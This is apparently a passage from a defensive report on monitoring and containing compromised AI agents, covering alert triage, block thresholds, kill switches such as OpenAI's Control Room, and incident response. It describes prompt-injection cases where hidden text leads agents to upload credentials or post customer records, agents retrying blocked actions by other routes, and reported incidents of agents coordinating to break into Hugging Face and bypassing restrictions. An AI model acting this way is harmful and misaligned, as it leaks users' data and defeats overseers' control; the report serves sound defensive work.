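Grouping also gives the detector several chances to catch an attack. If a compromised session contained five harmful actions and the detector's misses were independent, it would miss all five in about one in 7,000 such sessions. But misses are rarely independent, because a detector that accepts one plausible-looking action will probably accept a similar one.

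Grouping alerts can hide the one that matters. A reviewer who recognises nine alerts from a build script may close the session without reading the tenth, which could be the upload at A7. Showing one example of each type of alert, with the highest-scoring first, makes this less likely. Grouping can also cause delay. In case A, the agent finishes its task 79 seconds after the upload, so a summary sent at the end of the session can't prevent the leak. And if an attacker spreads the work over many sessions, each group may contain only one weak alert.

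The best evidence on combining related alerts comes from Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, who tested the method on eight collections of alerts. They ranked the alerts instead of setting a threshold, using five signs: the severity of the rule, the number of alerts close together, the variety of rules involved, the rarity of the alert and the irregularity of its timing. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and the combined method averaged 0.92 when the weights for each collection were set using the other seven.

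In the collection with the smallest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. An analyst who read the top 10% of the combined ranking would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. The analyst would still read about 20 false alerts for each true one.

The best settings in these tests used alerts from both before and after the one being ranked, which can mean waiting half an hour to rank it. With earlier alerts only, the average AUROC fell to 0.75. A system that has to decide on A7 while the upload is on hold has only those earlier alerts. Only one of the eight collections contained ordinary activity from a real company, and the tests did not involve AI agents.

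Rarity alone ranked alerts no better than chance on average, although Yang and colleagues found that rare patterns could help isolate attacks. Rarity probably did poorly because attack alerts aren't always rare. In several of the eight collections, the attack produced a third or more of all alerts. An operator should therefore be cautious about giving a high score to everything an agent does for the first time.

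### Choosing between allowing and blocking

When the system acts without a person, the threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, M the cost of missing an attack (called H in the comparison of default actions), and F the cost of blocking a harmless action. Using the average costs from that comparison, blocking is cheaper than allowing when

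qM > (1 − q)F,

which is the same as

q > F/(F + M).

If a missed attack costs $10,000 and a wrongful block costs $200, it makes sense to block any action whose probability of being an attack is above 200/10,200, or about 2%. That includes an action that is 97% likely to be harmless, because one missed attack costs as much as 50 wrongful blocks.

In the earlier example, a flagged action has a 2.03% chance of being harmful, which is just above this threshold. Blocking all the flagged actions would prevent about $83,000 of harm a day and cost $80,000 in wrongful blocks. If only one action a day were harmful, the same detector would prevent about $8,300 of harm at the same cost, so the operator would do better to allow the flagged actions.

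The formula assumes that a correct block costs nothing and prevents all the harm. It also leaves out the option of asking a person, which has its own cost. M is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to try a range of values. With F at $200, the threshold is 3.8% if a missed attack costs $5,000 and 0.4% if it costs $50,000.

A single threshold for all actions is wrong because both costs vary. The amounts below are invented:

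| Action | Cost of a miss (M) | Cost of a wrongful block (F) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a project file that version control can restore | $100 | $50 | 33% |
| The agent restarts a failing service during an outage | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% |
| The agent uploads an archive to a new host, as at A7 | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |
| The agent posts several customers' records publicly, as at B4 | $100,000 | $20 | 0.02% |

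The edit and the restart have the same threshold for different reasons. A bad edit does little damage. Restarting can do a lot of damage if it goes badly, but blocking a necessary restart prolongs the outage.

For the public comment, the threshold is too low for a risk score to help much. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of such comments are harmful, an operator would need about 15,000 past examples, none of them harmful. A fixed rule that stops the comment is more practical.

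The formula requires a probability, so it doesn't work with uncalibrated scores such as ClawSentry's or a model reviewer's raw percentage. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 1,000 actions a 10% chance of harm, but only five are harmful. An operator who trusted that rating would block all 1,000, which would prevent $50,000 of harm but cost $199,000 in wrongful blocks.

A score can also rank events well without giving accurate probabilities. In one of their collections, Uetz and colleagues obtained a good AUROC of 0.84, but when they weighted each type of alert equally, the scores were less accurate as probabilities than a constant 50%.

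An operator without a calibrated score can choose the threshold directly from labelled events. For each possible threshold, the operator multiplies the expected number of missed attacks by M and the expected number of wrongful blocks by F, then adds the two results. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total. As with a calibrated score, the operator needs to correct the counts for the rarity of real attacks.

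A team can also rank its alerts and review as many as it has time for. At five minutes per alert, ten hours of review covers 120 alerts. This limits the workload, but the miss rate depends on how many people are on duty, even if the harm from a missed attack would justify hiring more.

### What ClawSentry cost in legitimate work

Wang and colleagues measured the cost of ClawSentry to legitimate work in three separate tests:

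| Result | What the researchers counted | Was an attack present? |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% of tasks completed | 58 harmless tasks with harmless skills, on four combinations of agent and model | No |
| 5.7% and 7.5% of packages wrongly blocked | 53 harmless skill packages, judged by two different reviewer models | No, but the reviewers also judged 48 malicious packages |
| 6.7 percentage points fewer tasks completed | 60 tasks with a poisoned skill, with and without ClawSentry | Yes, in every task |

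The 98.7% completion rate is the closest measure of how much ClawSentry disrupts ordinary use. The agents completed every task without ClawSentry, so the defence caused a loss of 1.3 points, or roughly three tasks in about 230 runs. The figure doesn't include delays, or blocked actions that the agents worked around.

The second test covers only the decision to admit a skill before its first use. One reviewer blocked four of the 53 harmless packages and caught all 48 malicious ones. The other blocked three harmless packages and caught 43 malicious ones. With so few packages, the first reviewer's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. Almost half the packages were malicious, a far larger share than an operator would expect. If one package in 1,000 were malicious and the first reviewer's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of the packages it blocked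 would be malicious.

Package review blocked 7.5% of harmless packages, while agents completed 98.7% of harmless tasks in the main tests. These rates aren't directly comparable because neither package reviewer was the model used in the main tests, and most of the packages came from a different collection. An agent can also sometimes complete a task without the blocked skill.

The third result is that agents with a poisoned skill completed fewer tasks with ClawSentry (15 of 60) than with no defence (19). Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to overblocking, made worse because nobody was present to approve the actions that ClawSentry deferred. Chance could also explain much of the four-task difference. The poisoned skills had a larger effect on completion. The agent completed 30 tasks with harmless skills of the same type and no defence, and 26 with no skill.

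The 0.4% in the earlier calculation is a rate per action, so none of these results can replace it. To predict the number of false alarms, an operator has to count wrongly flagged actions in the agents' ordinary work.

### Alert fatigue in security operations

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention as they handle many alerts, most of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests ways to measure it, including the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on and the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious. A security operations centre can get the first figure from its ticket system, but the second requires someone to recheck the analysts' decisions.

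Experiments suggest that people get worse at finding threats when threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms that were real 52% of the time and another on alarms that were real 12% of the time. Both groups then judged a set of alarms in which 32% were real. The group trained on the higher rate found more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms. In another study, people got worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. In the worked example, only 2% of alarms are real, well below even the 12% in the Dutt study.

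Yang and colleagues summarise two studies of security analysts. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 members of security operations centres, who complained about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alerts but, surprisingly, weren't worried about false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues then interviewed 20 more people, who attributed most "false positives" to benign triggers, meaning correct alerts set off by legitimate activity. This suggests that much of an analyst's work is finding the legitimate explanation for a correct alert, and a more accurate detector wouldn't reduce that work.

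Recent surveys confirm that the burden is common, though most have commercial sponsors. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), false positives were the leading operational burden. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 responses from people working in security operations. They most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, and also complained of uncorrelated alerts and missing context. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. It also calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy 94 analysts. TandemTrace, which sponsored the paper, sells AI tools for security teams and so has an interest in such numbers.

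The share of false alarms varies widely depending on what people count. SC Media reports that 71% of the alerts sent to customers of the security firm Arctic Wolf between May 2024 and April 2025 were false. The other 29% were real, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing centre, but Yang and colleagues counted every alert from the network monitor, including those from failed attacks.

The experiments and surveys make alert fatigue a reasonable assumption when designing a defence for agents. However, the surveys rely on self-reports, and none of these figures measures how many attacks analysts missed because they were tired. Uetz and colleagues measured the ranking of alerts but not its effect on analysts, and they call for studies of that effect.

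### What each remedy can miss

The quickest way to reduce false alarms is suppression, where an analyst adds an exclusion to a noisy rule. But an attack may also match the exclusion, and the rule would then miss it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique.

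An old exclusion may still be correct, and a company's private rules may be better maintained. But any ordinary program could meet 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path by using a suitable file name. This matters for coding agents, which name files as part of their work. An exclusion is safer if it depends on something the agent can't set, such as the identity of the company's build service. The exclusions to review first are the broad ones that an attacker can easily meet.

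Better-designed rules can reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that network rules created significantly more work when they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched general characteristics, which people write to catch more attacks, also created more work. A narrower rule may miss variants of the attack, and limiting repeated alerts can hide a later event that differs from the first.

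Grouping keeps every alert on record, so analysts can still find a missed attack later. Its main risks are that analysts see a harmful alert late or overlook it among familiar ones. Suppression makes missed attacks harder to find because excluded events leave no alert to review.

Giving reviewers better context doesn't change the number of alerts, but it shortens the time each one takes. In case B, an alert that the agent read 40 customer records is hard to judge alone. If the ticket appears beside it, the reviewer can see that the task concerned one customer's late delivery. Adding context is the most direct way to handle benign triggers, because their explanation usually lies outside the alert. It fails when the context is false, as when a hidden instruction in the ticket claims that the customer needs all 40 records. The reviewer should therefore be able to tell which text came from an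 outsider.

In automated triage, software examines the alerts first and closes those it classifies as harmless. Suppose it closes 90% of the false alarms in the worked example and wrongly closes 10% of the true alerts. Reviewers would then have about 47 alerts a day instead of 408, which would take four hours to review instead of 34. Precision would rise to about 16%, but the share of attacks that reviewers see would fall from 83% to 75%.

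That loss could be larger for compromised agents. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that triage tools based on statistics, such as event frequency, are poorly suited to attacks that use legitimate commands, and a compromised agent uses such commands by default. A triage model that receives the same text as the original detector may also make the same mistakes. Organisations often lack a process for catching these errors. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

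Operators can check automated triage by having people read a random sample of the closed alerts, but with a small sample they find errors slowly. In this example, the software closes about 361 alerts a day, of which 0.8 are harmful on average, so a person who read 20 of them each day would come across a harmful one about once every three weeks. Operators would discover a weakness sooner if they added staged attacks, because they already know which of those alerts the software should have kept open.

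## Containing a suspected agent in steps

Containment is any step that limits what a suspected agent can do. An operator can hold a single tool call, cut a machine off from the network, or choose something in between. Stronger steps usually interrupt more legitimate work, so they need better evidence. The steps also act in different places, and a strong step in the wrong place can do nothing to reduce the harm.

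### Seven steps

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Record more | Nothing | Everything |
| Hold one action | One tool call | Other calls, and programs the agent has already started |
| Remove write or outbound access | Changes to data, or connections to outside hosts | Reading, and work that doesn't need the lost access |
| Revoke credentials | New requests with those credentials | Local commands, and access through other credentials |
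| Pause the session | The agent's next tool call | Programs and scheduled jobs the agent has already set up, and other sessions |
| Stop the model's output | Any further choice by the model in that job | The same programs and scheduled jobs |
| Isolate the machine | All its network traffic | Local programs, and anything the agent has started in a cloud service |

The steps also differ in how fast they act and how easily the operator can reverse them:

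| Step | How fast it acts | How to undo it | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more | From the next event | Return to normal logging | One weak sign, such as a host the agent has never contacted |
| Hold one action | Before the call runs | Release the call or refuse it | A medium risk score, or a call with no clear link to the task |
| Remove write or outbound access | At the next call, if a gateway checks every call | Restore the permission | A likely injection in a task that doesn't need the access |
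| Revoke credentials | At once, or when existing tokens expire | Issue new credentials to every legitimate user of the old ones | A sign that someone has copied or misused them |
| Pause the session | Usually when the current call ends | Resume it, or start a new one | Two linked signs, such as A5 followed by A7 |
| Stop the model's output | Within 35 seconds in OpenAI's system | Authorise the job again | A session that ignores a pause, or several agents acting together |
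| Isolate the machine | When the order reaches the machine or its network switch | Reconnect it, usually after a rebuild | Unknown programs on the machine, or altered logs |

A revoked credential can keep working for longer than an operator expects. Some services check every request against a central list, so they reject a revoked credential immediately. Others accept a token until it expires, which may be an hour later. The operator should find out in advance which services accept tokens until they expire, and give those tokens short lifetimes.

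Pausing a session and stopping the model's output have similar effects, but different software carries them out. A pause usually relies on the agent's own framework to stop making calls. A separate system can stop the output by refusing to run the model, even if the framework is faulty or has been altered.

Isolating a machine is often the most complete step for an ordinary infected laptop, but it may not contain an agent connected to many tools and services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 gave this warning and wanted more work on revoking credentials and on limiting what an agent is authorised to do. In case B, for example, isolating the agent's machine would leave the comment in the support system.

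The earlier formula for wrongful blocks also applies to each step. In an invented example, a missed attack costs $20,000. A hold that costs $5 in delay is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.025%, while isolating a machine at a cost of $2,000 is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds about 9%. The formula assumes that the step prevents the harm.

### Containing case A

The first chance to contain the agent in case A comes at A4, when it opens the setup guide. Suppose a scan of the file flags the hidden text. The flag could easily be a false alarm, since setup guides are full of instructions. Removing outbound access for the session is still reasonable, because the agent can repair this test without the internet. The agent could then finish the job, and the upload at A7 would fail.

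ClawSentry similarly lets an operator give a session a profile that records the authority its task requires. Wang and colleagues designed the profile so that it can make a decision stricter but can't reverse a block by another part of the system. Only the operator's own channels can grant authority, so a sentence in a setup guide can't give the session more.

If the first sign is A5, the system has 11 seconds before the upload. That is enough time for an automatic hold or the removal of outbound access, but a system that can take up to 35 seconds to stop the model's output may be too slow. An order given at A5 might not take effect until 10:01:45, 24 seconds after the upload.

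After holding the upload, the system should pause the session, because the agent has read a credentials file, packed it and tried to send it. The developer can continue in a new session without the poisoned guide. Resuming the old session would be risky even after refusing the upload, because the hidden instruction is still in the model's input. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, with poisoned skills, blocking an action stops the agent's current course of action but doesn't return it to the one it would have taken without the attack.

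The operator also has to decide which credentials to revoke. The agent works under the developer's account, so revoking that account's access would lock the developer out too, and it might leave the credentials in the file valid. Replacing the credentials in the file is the most urgent step if the upload succeeded, because someone who already has a copy can still use them after the agent is paused or the laptop is isolated. It is still a sensible precaution if the system stopped the upload.

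### Containing case B

In case B, the best single step is to hold the comment at B4. The company can also remove the agent's permission to write public comments while letting it write internal notes. A person could then read the draft and send the customer a proper reply.

Stopping the model's output might work here if the system notices the unusual reads early. The agent makes its twentieth read at about 14:00:49. A stop order given then would take effect by 14:01:24 at the latest, 18 seconds before the comment. An order given only after the last read, at 14:01:30, could take effect 23 seconds after the comment.

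Revoking the support agent's service account would interrupt every other ticket it is handling. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga recommends giving each agent a separate, short-lived credential with limited access, which makes revocation much less disruptive. If each session also has its own credential, the company can revoke one without interrupting the others.

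If the agent has already posted the comment, containing the agent won't remove it. Staff have to hide the comment and check the support system's log to see who opened it. They also need to take the original ticket out of the queue, because another session that opens it will read the same hidden instruction.

### Why milder steps are not always safer

A warning doesn't interrupt any work, but it leaves the decision with the suspected agent, as does AgentSpec's option of asking the agent's own model to reconsider. Wang and colleagues compared three responses to a skill package flagged by ClawSentry's review. They ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M3 on the same 60 attack cases for each response, and left out a few runs that failed for technical reasons.

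| Response to the flagged package | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 8.47% (5 of 59) | 18.64% (11 of 59) |
| Give the agent feedback during the run | 10.53% (6 of 57) | 17.54% (10 of 57) |
| Give the agent a warning | 24.56% (14 of 57) | 21.05% (12 of 57) |

Refusal and feedback differ by only one successful attack, so the test can't establish which is safer. The difference between refusal and a warning is larger than chance would usually produce. With the warning, the agent completed only one more task than it did when the system refused the package.

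Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the warning did so badly. The user may have asked for the skill, in which case the request outranks a later warning. The model may also have read the package before receiving the warning. Both problems could arise in case A if the system added a warning to the text of the setup guide. An alert to the operator avoids them because a person outside the session can act on it.

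Refusing one action can also be too mild if the agent can try again. It might rewrite the command, spread the work over several calls or use another tool. ClawSentry therefore keeps a record of denied effects for the rest of the session, including the requested capability and target. It also records actions still waiting for a decision, so that the agent can't get around a hold by trying another method.

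ClawSentry compares a new call with these records before its normal review. Fixed rules handle exact repeats, as well as destructive effects that ClawSentry has already denied. A possible repeat through another tool goes to the L3 reviewer. For the remaining doubtful cases, a language model decides only whether the call follows up an earlier denied or deferred action, and if it does, the call also goes to L3.

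When Wang and colleagues removed this record, successful attacks rose only from 7 of 55 cases to 11 of 57, and completed tasks rose from 14 to 17. Chance could explain a difference this small, so the test is only weak evidence of how much the record helps. Keeping the record still makes sense, because a system without a record of its refusals has to judge each new attempt as if it were the first.

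In case A, removing outbound access after the first refused upload would be simpler than recognising every later attempt. An operator can therefore start with a narrow step and move to a broader one when the agent tries to produce the same effect again.

Stronger steps can also do unnecessary damage. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns in its framework for responding to AI incidents that an organisation may end up suspending an entire system if it can't tell how far an incident has spread. Good records let the operator choose a smaller step. In case B, a log that links all 40 reads to one session would let the company pause that session and leave the other tickets alone.

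### How OpenAI's Control Room stops a model

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop jobs in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must also have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
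2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If Control Room receives an order to stop the job, it records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses further requests.

OpenAI put the check in its inference engines because they have fewer and more uniform code paths than research jobs, whose code many teams write and change. This makes the check easier to maintain. The check also works when a job ignores an order to stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can send Control Room a stop order.

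The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the system caches recent permissions to handle a large volume of requests. A job may continue to get output until its cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, someone had to shut down a flagged run by hand in September, about 2.5 hours after it was detected.

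If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The design prevents an attacker from freeing an agent by disabling Control Room, but one fault can also stop a great deal of legitimate work. That may be acceptable for research, but a company whose support agents depend on a similar service would need people ready to take over the tickets.

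Refusing further output doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as uploading a file, posting a public comment or stealing a password. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that the job's process may keep running without the model. A script the agent has already written could therefore finish, and so could a task it has scheduled for later, like the one Bao and colleagues traced. The operator has to find and stop these programs separately.

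Control Room also has no authority over models that run elsewhere. OpenAI continually checks its own infrastructure for models that bypass the service, according to The Insider. But in the September incident, a research model reached another chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Cutting off a job's access to OpenAI's models wouldn't stop a process that is still running from using an outside model, so the operator also has to close the process's outbound connections.

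OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room, and CIOL notes that there are no figures on how often the company has used it to stop a job or how many of those stops were mistaken. The design is convincing because it doesn't rely on the suspected job's cooperation, but the 35-second limit is OpenAI's own claim.

A company that buys access to a model can build a smaller version by sending all model requests through its own gateway, giving each session an identifier and refusing requests from any session it has stopped. The agent must have no other way to reach a model, so the company must keep the provider's key in the gateway and out of the agent's environment.

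### When many agents act together

Most of these steps assume that the operator has found the agent responsible, but an attack can involve many agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. These agents were among about 1,200 that used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Date in 2026 | Detection or containment |
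|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitor detects a port sweep. OpenAI's staff trace it to the evaluation but advise against stopping the run |
| July 11 to 13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual identity-related calls leads OpenAI to the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and starts to contain them |

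Stopping one session would have made little difference. Even if OpenAI had identified and stopped 95% of the 700 agents, the remaining 35 could still have read what the others had posted on the board, and a new agent could have continued from those messages. The operator has to contain the group through something its members share.

An operator could stop the agents by job identifier. Control Room stops output from every model and engine associated with the same identifier, so a single order could stop all the agents in one evaluation. If the agents belonged to several jobs, the operator would first have to find all the identifiers. The operator could also close the channel the agents use to communicate. This would stop them from sharing further results, but each agent would keep running with whatever it had already learned.

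Revoking a shared credential can also stop a group, but it may affect agents not involved in the incident. Revoking the credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared would have been a much bigger step than cutting off a single evaluation. If each job has its own credential, the operator can revoke one job's access and leave the others running.

The July 19 alert came too late to prevent the intrusion, even with an instant stop. The best opportunity to prevent it was in the two weeks after the port sweep. In hindsight, pausing the whole run or removing its outbound access on June 27 might have prevented the break-in with fairly little disruption, because an evaluation can usually be restarted later.

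### Evidence and restarting

A guide that NIST published on October 16, 2026, together with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

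The guide is mainly about agents that leave their task on their own. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" must involve significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Cases A and B fall outside this definition because hidden instructions caused them. The TechRadar article criticises this exclusion. It also criticises the guide's recommended monitoring, which covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but not identity records such as the use of access tokens. This is a serious gap for a company with a case like B, since a deployed agent does much of its work through such tokens. The guide's advice on evidence, stopping and restarting is still useful for hijacked agents.

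On evidence, the guide recommends keeping what investigators need to reconstruct the incident, including:

- the model's weights and saved training versions
- the environment in which the agent ran
- network logs and time-stamped records of tool calls
- reasoning traces
- actions that the system rejected.

A company that buys access to a model can't save the model's weights, but it can record the exact version and settings. In case A, it should also keep the setup guide, the archive and the upload request, even if the system refused it. ExecutiveGov notes that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce the incident later.

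The order of the steps affects how much evidence survives. Ending a process erases what it held in memory, and rebuilding a machine erases its disk. If the machine isn't doing further harm, the operator can preserve both by isolating it and leaving it switched on. If the harm is continuing, the operator should stop it first, even if some evidence is lost.

Investigators may also need old logs. In the TechRadar article's example, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and no one detected it for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant entries by then. The guide also recommends that people verify the main facts and that investigators cross-check them with models from a different family, since a related model might repeat the same mistake.

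The guide recommends shutting down affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover failures of the monitor and tampering with it. Otherwise, an agent could continue unwatched after its monitor fails. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, which is a practical reason to automate the first steps.

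The guide also calls for revoking every credential the agent accessed, rebuilding affected environments and removing anything that could restart the activity, such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel. In case A, the credentials include those in the file and those the agent used for its work.

Before restarting, the operator should rebuild the agent's software, tool settings and environment from versions it has verified, and fix or report the weaknesses the agent used. It should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown controls work. The guide also recommends checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Because an agent may not make the same choices twice, the operator should send the recorded tool calls through the stronger controls, in a copy of the environment where they can't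 do harm. For case A, the replay should show that the system stops the upload at A7 and still lets the agent correct the code.

The operator should then record why it decided to restart and which risks remain. According to The Vanguard USA, the guide advises resuming only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. The agent can restart with less access than before. The Insider reports that when OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after the September incident, it kept the models disconnected from the internet.

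## When to ask a human reviewer

A system can hold an action automatically, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. Escalation means handing that decision to a human reviewer. People are slower and more expensive than software, and their attention fades, so the operator should choose in advance which decisions to send them.

### Five tests for escalation

Five questions help to decide whether an event should go to a person:

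- Can the action be undone?
- How much is at stake?
- Is the evidence ambiguous?
- Does the person know something the system doesn't?
- Can the person answer before harm occurs?

How easily an action can be undone is separate from how much harm it could do. A bad edit may break a large program, but version control can restore it in a minute. Nobody can take back a message that gives a customer's address to a stranger, even though it affects only one person. An action that is easy to undo can usually go ahead, and a person can review it later.

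When the evidence is clear, human review mostly adds delay. In case B, the agent has no support-related reason to send 40 customers' records to an outsider, so the system can block the comment without asking a reviewer. A reply that mentions one other customer, such as the neighbour who took in the parcel, is harder to judge.

A human reviewer can improve on the system's judgement only if they know something the system doesn't. The developer in case A knows whether the task called for an upload, while a security analyst on the night shift probably doesn't. Anthropic describes a similar event among its own staff, in which an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for what to do next. The user could specify where the report was allowed to go, which the command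 itself didn't show.

Nobody can react in the 11 seconds between A5 and A7, but if the system holds the upload, the developer can answer later and nothing leaks in the meantime. A hold doesn't help when waiting is harmful, as when the held action is restarting a failing service.

| Event | What the tests show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent edits a project file | Version control can restore the file | Allow it and check a sample later |
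| The coding agent wants a password for a database test | The developer knows whether the test needs it | Hold the read and ask the developer |
| The coding agent uploads an archive that contains credentials, as at A7 | Nobody can recall the data, and the task doesn't need an upload | Block it, then have a person review the session |
| The support agent's reply names a second customer | Support staff can find out where the parcel went | Hold the reply and ask support staff |
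| The support agent's comment contains 40 customers' records, as at B4 | The harm is serious and the evidence is clear | Block it, then have a person review the session |
| An agent wants to restart a service during an outage | Both the restart and the delay can do damage | Call the engineer on duty and set a short time limit |

### Approval, review after containment, and audit

People can take part at three points. With prior approval, the action waits until a person decides whether to allow it. This can prevent harm, but it delays every legitimate action that needs approval.

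When review follows automatic containment, the system first blocks the action or pauses the session. A reviewer then decides whether to release the work, restore the agent's access or start an investigation. A false alarm still wastes time, but a slow answer doesn't let the attack continue. This suits A7 and B4.

In an audit, a person examines finished work. An audit can't prevent the harm it finds, but it doesn't interrupt anyone and can reveal a bad rule or a pattern across many sessions. An audit is enough for actions that are easy to undo.

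Many firms require prior approval where blocking first would be safer. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. 38% said an action outside an agent's scope requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said the system blocks it automatically. Such an action is often clear enough to block before anyone reviews it, and logging alone won't stop a leak.

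In the same survey, 53% of respondents said their agents act alone on low-risk tasks while people review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% let agents run fully autonomously. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers also describe stated policy, which may differ from what people do when they are busy.

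Response times are another reason to contain first. Case A is over in less than three minutes, but a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, found that detecting and responding to agent incidents took hours or even days.

### When review pays

The earlier formulas for the cost of allowing, blocking and reviewing an action also show when to ask a human reviewer. As before, p is the probability of harm, M the cost of a missed attack, F the cost of a wrongful block and r the cost of one review. Let c be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and assume for now that the reviewer never blocks harmless work. A review then costs r + p(1 − c)M on average, where the second term is the expected cost of attacks the reviewer misses.

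Review is cheaper than allowing when

r + p(1 − c)M < pM, which means p > r/(cM).

It is cheaper than blocking when

r + p(1 − c)M < (1 − p)F, which means p < (F − r)/((1 − c)M + F).

Suppose that a missed attack costs $10,000, a wrongful block $200 and a review $10. For a reviewer who catches 90% of attacks, the limits are

10/9,000 ≈ 0.11% and 190/1,200 ≈ 15.8%.

Human review is the cheapest choice when the risk is between 0.11% and 15.8%. At lower risk it is cheaper to allow the action, and at higher risk it is cheaper to block it.

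For a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of attacks, the limits are

10/1,360 ≈ 0.74% and 190/8,840 ≈ 2.1%.

The average cost per action shows how much depends on the reviewer:

| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Review, 90% caught | Review, 13.6% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $5 | $200 | $11 | $14 |
| 1% | $100 | $198 | $20 | $96 |
| 5% | $500 | $190 | $60 | $442 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $160 | $210 | $1,738 |

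When the chance of harm is 1%, asking the careful reviewer saves $80 compared with allowing the action, while asking the weak reviewer saves less than $4. When the chance is 5%, asking the weak reviewer costs more than twice as much as blocking the action.

As c falls, the two limits move towards the threshold at which allowing and blocking cost the same, which is about 2% here. They meet when

c = r(M + F)/(MF) = 5.1%.

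If the reviewer catches a smaller share than this, review is never the cheapest choice, however uncertain the system is.

Real reviewers also block harmless work. If the careful reviewer wrongly blocked 5% of harmless actions, that would add almost $10 to the average review, and the lower limit would double to about 0.22%. The formula also treats c as fixed, so it leaves out any loss of attention from repeated requests. If people do become less attentive with each request, an unnecessary question makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next attack.

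### A test of people against a classifier

The 13.6% figure comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran.

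The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode, tested on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
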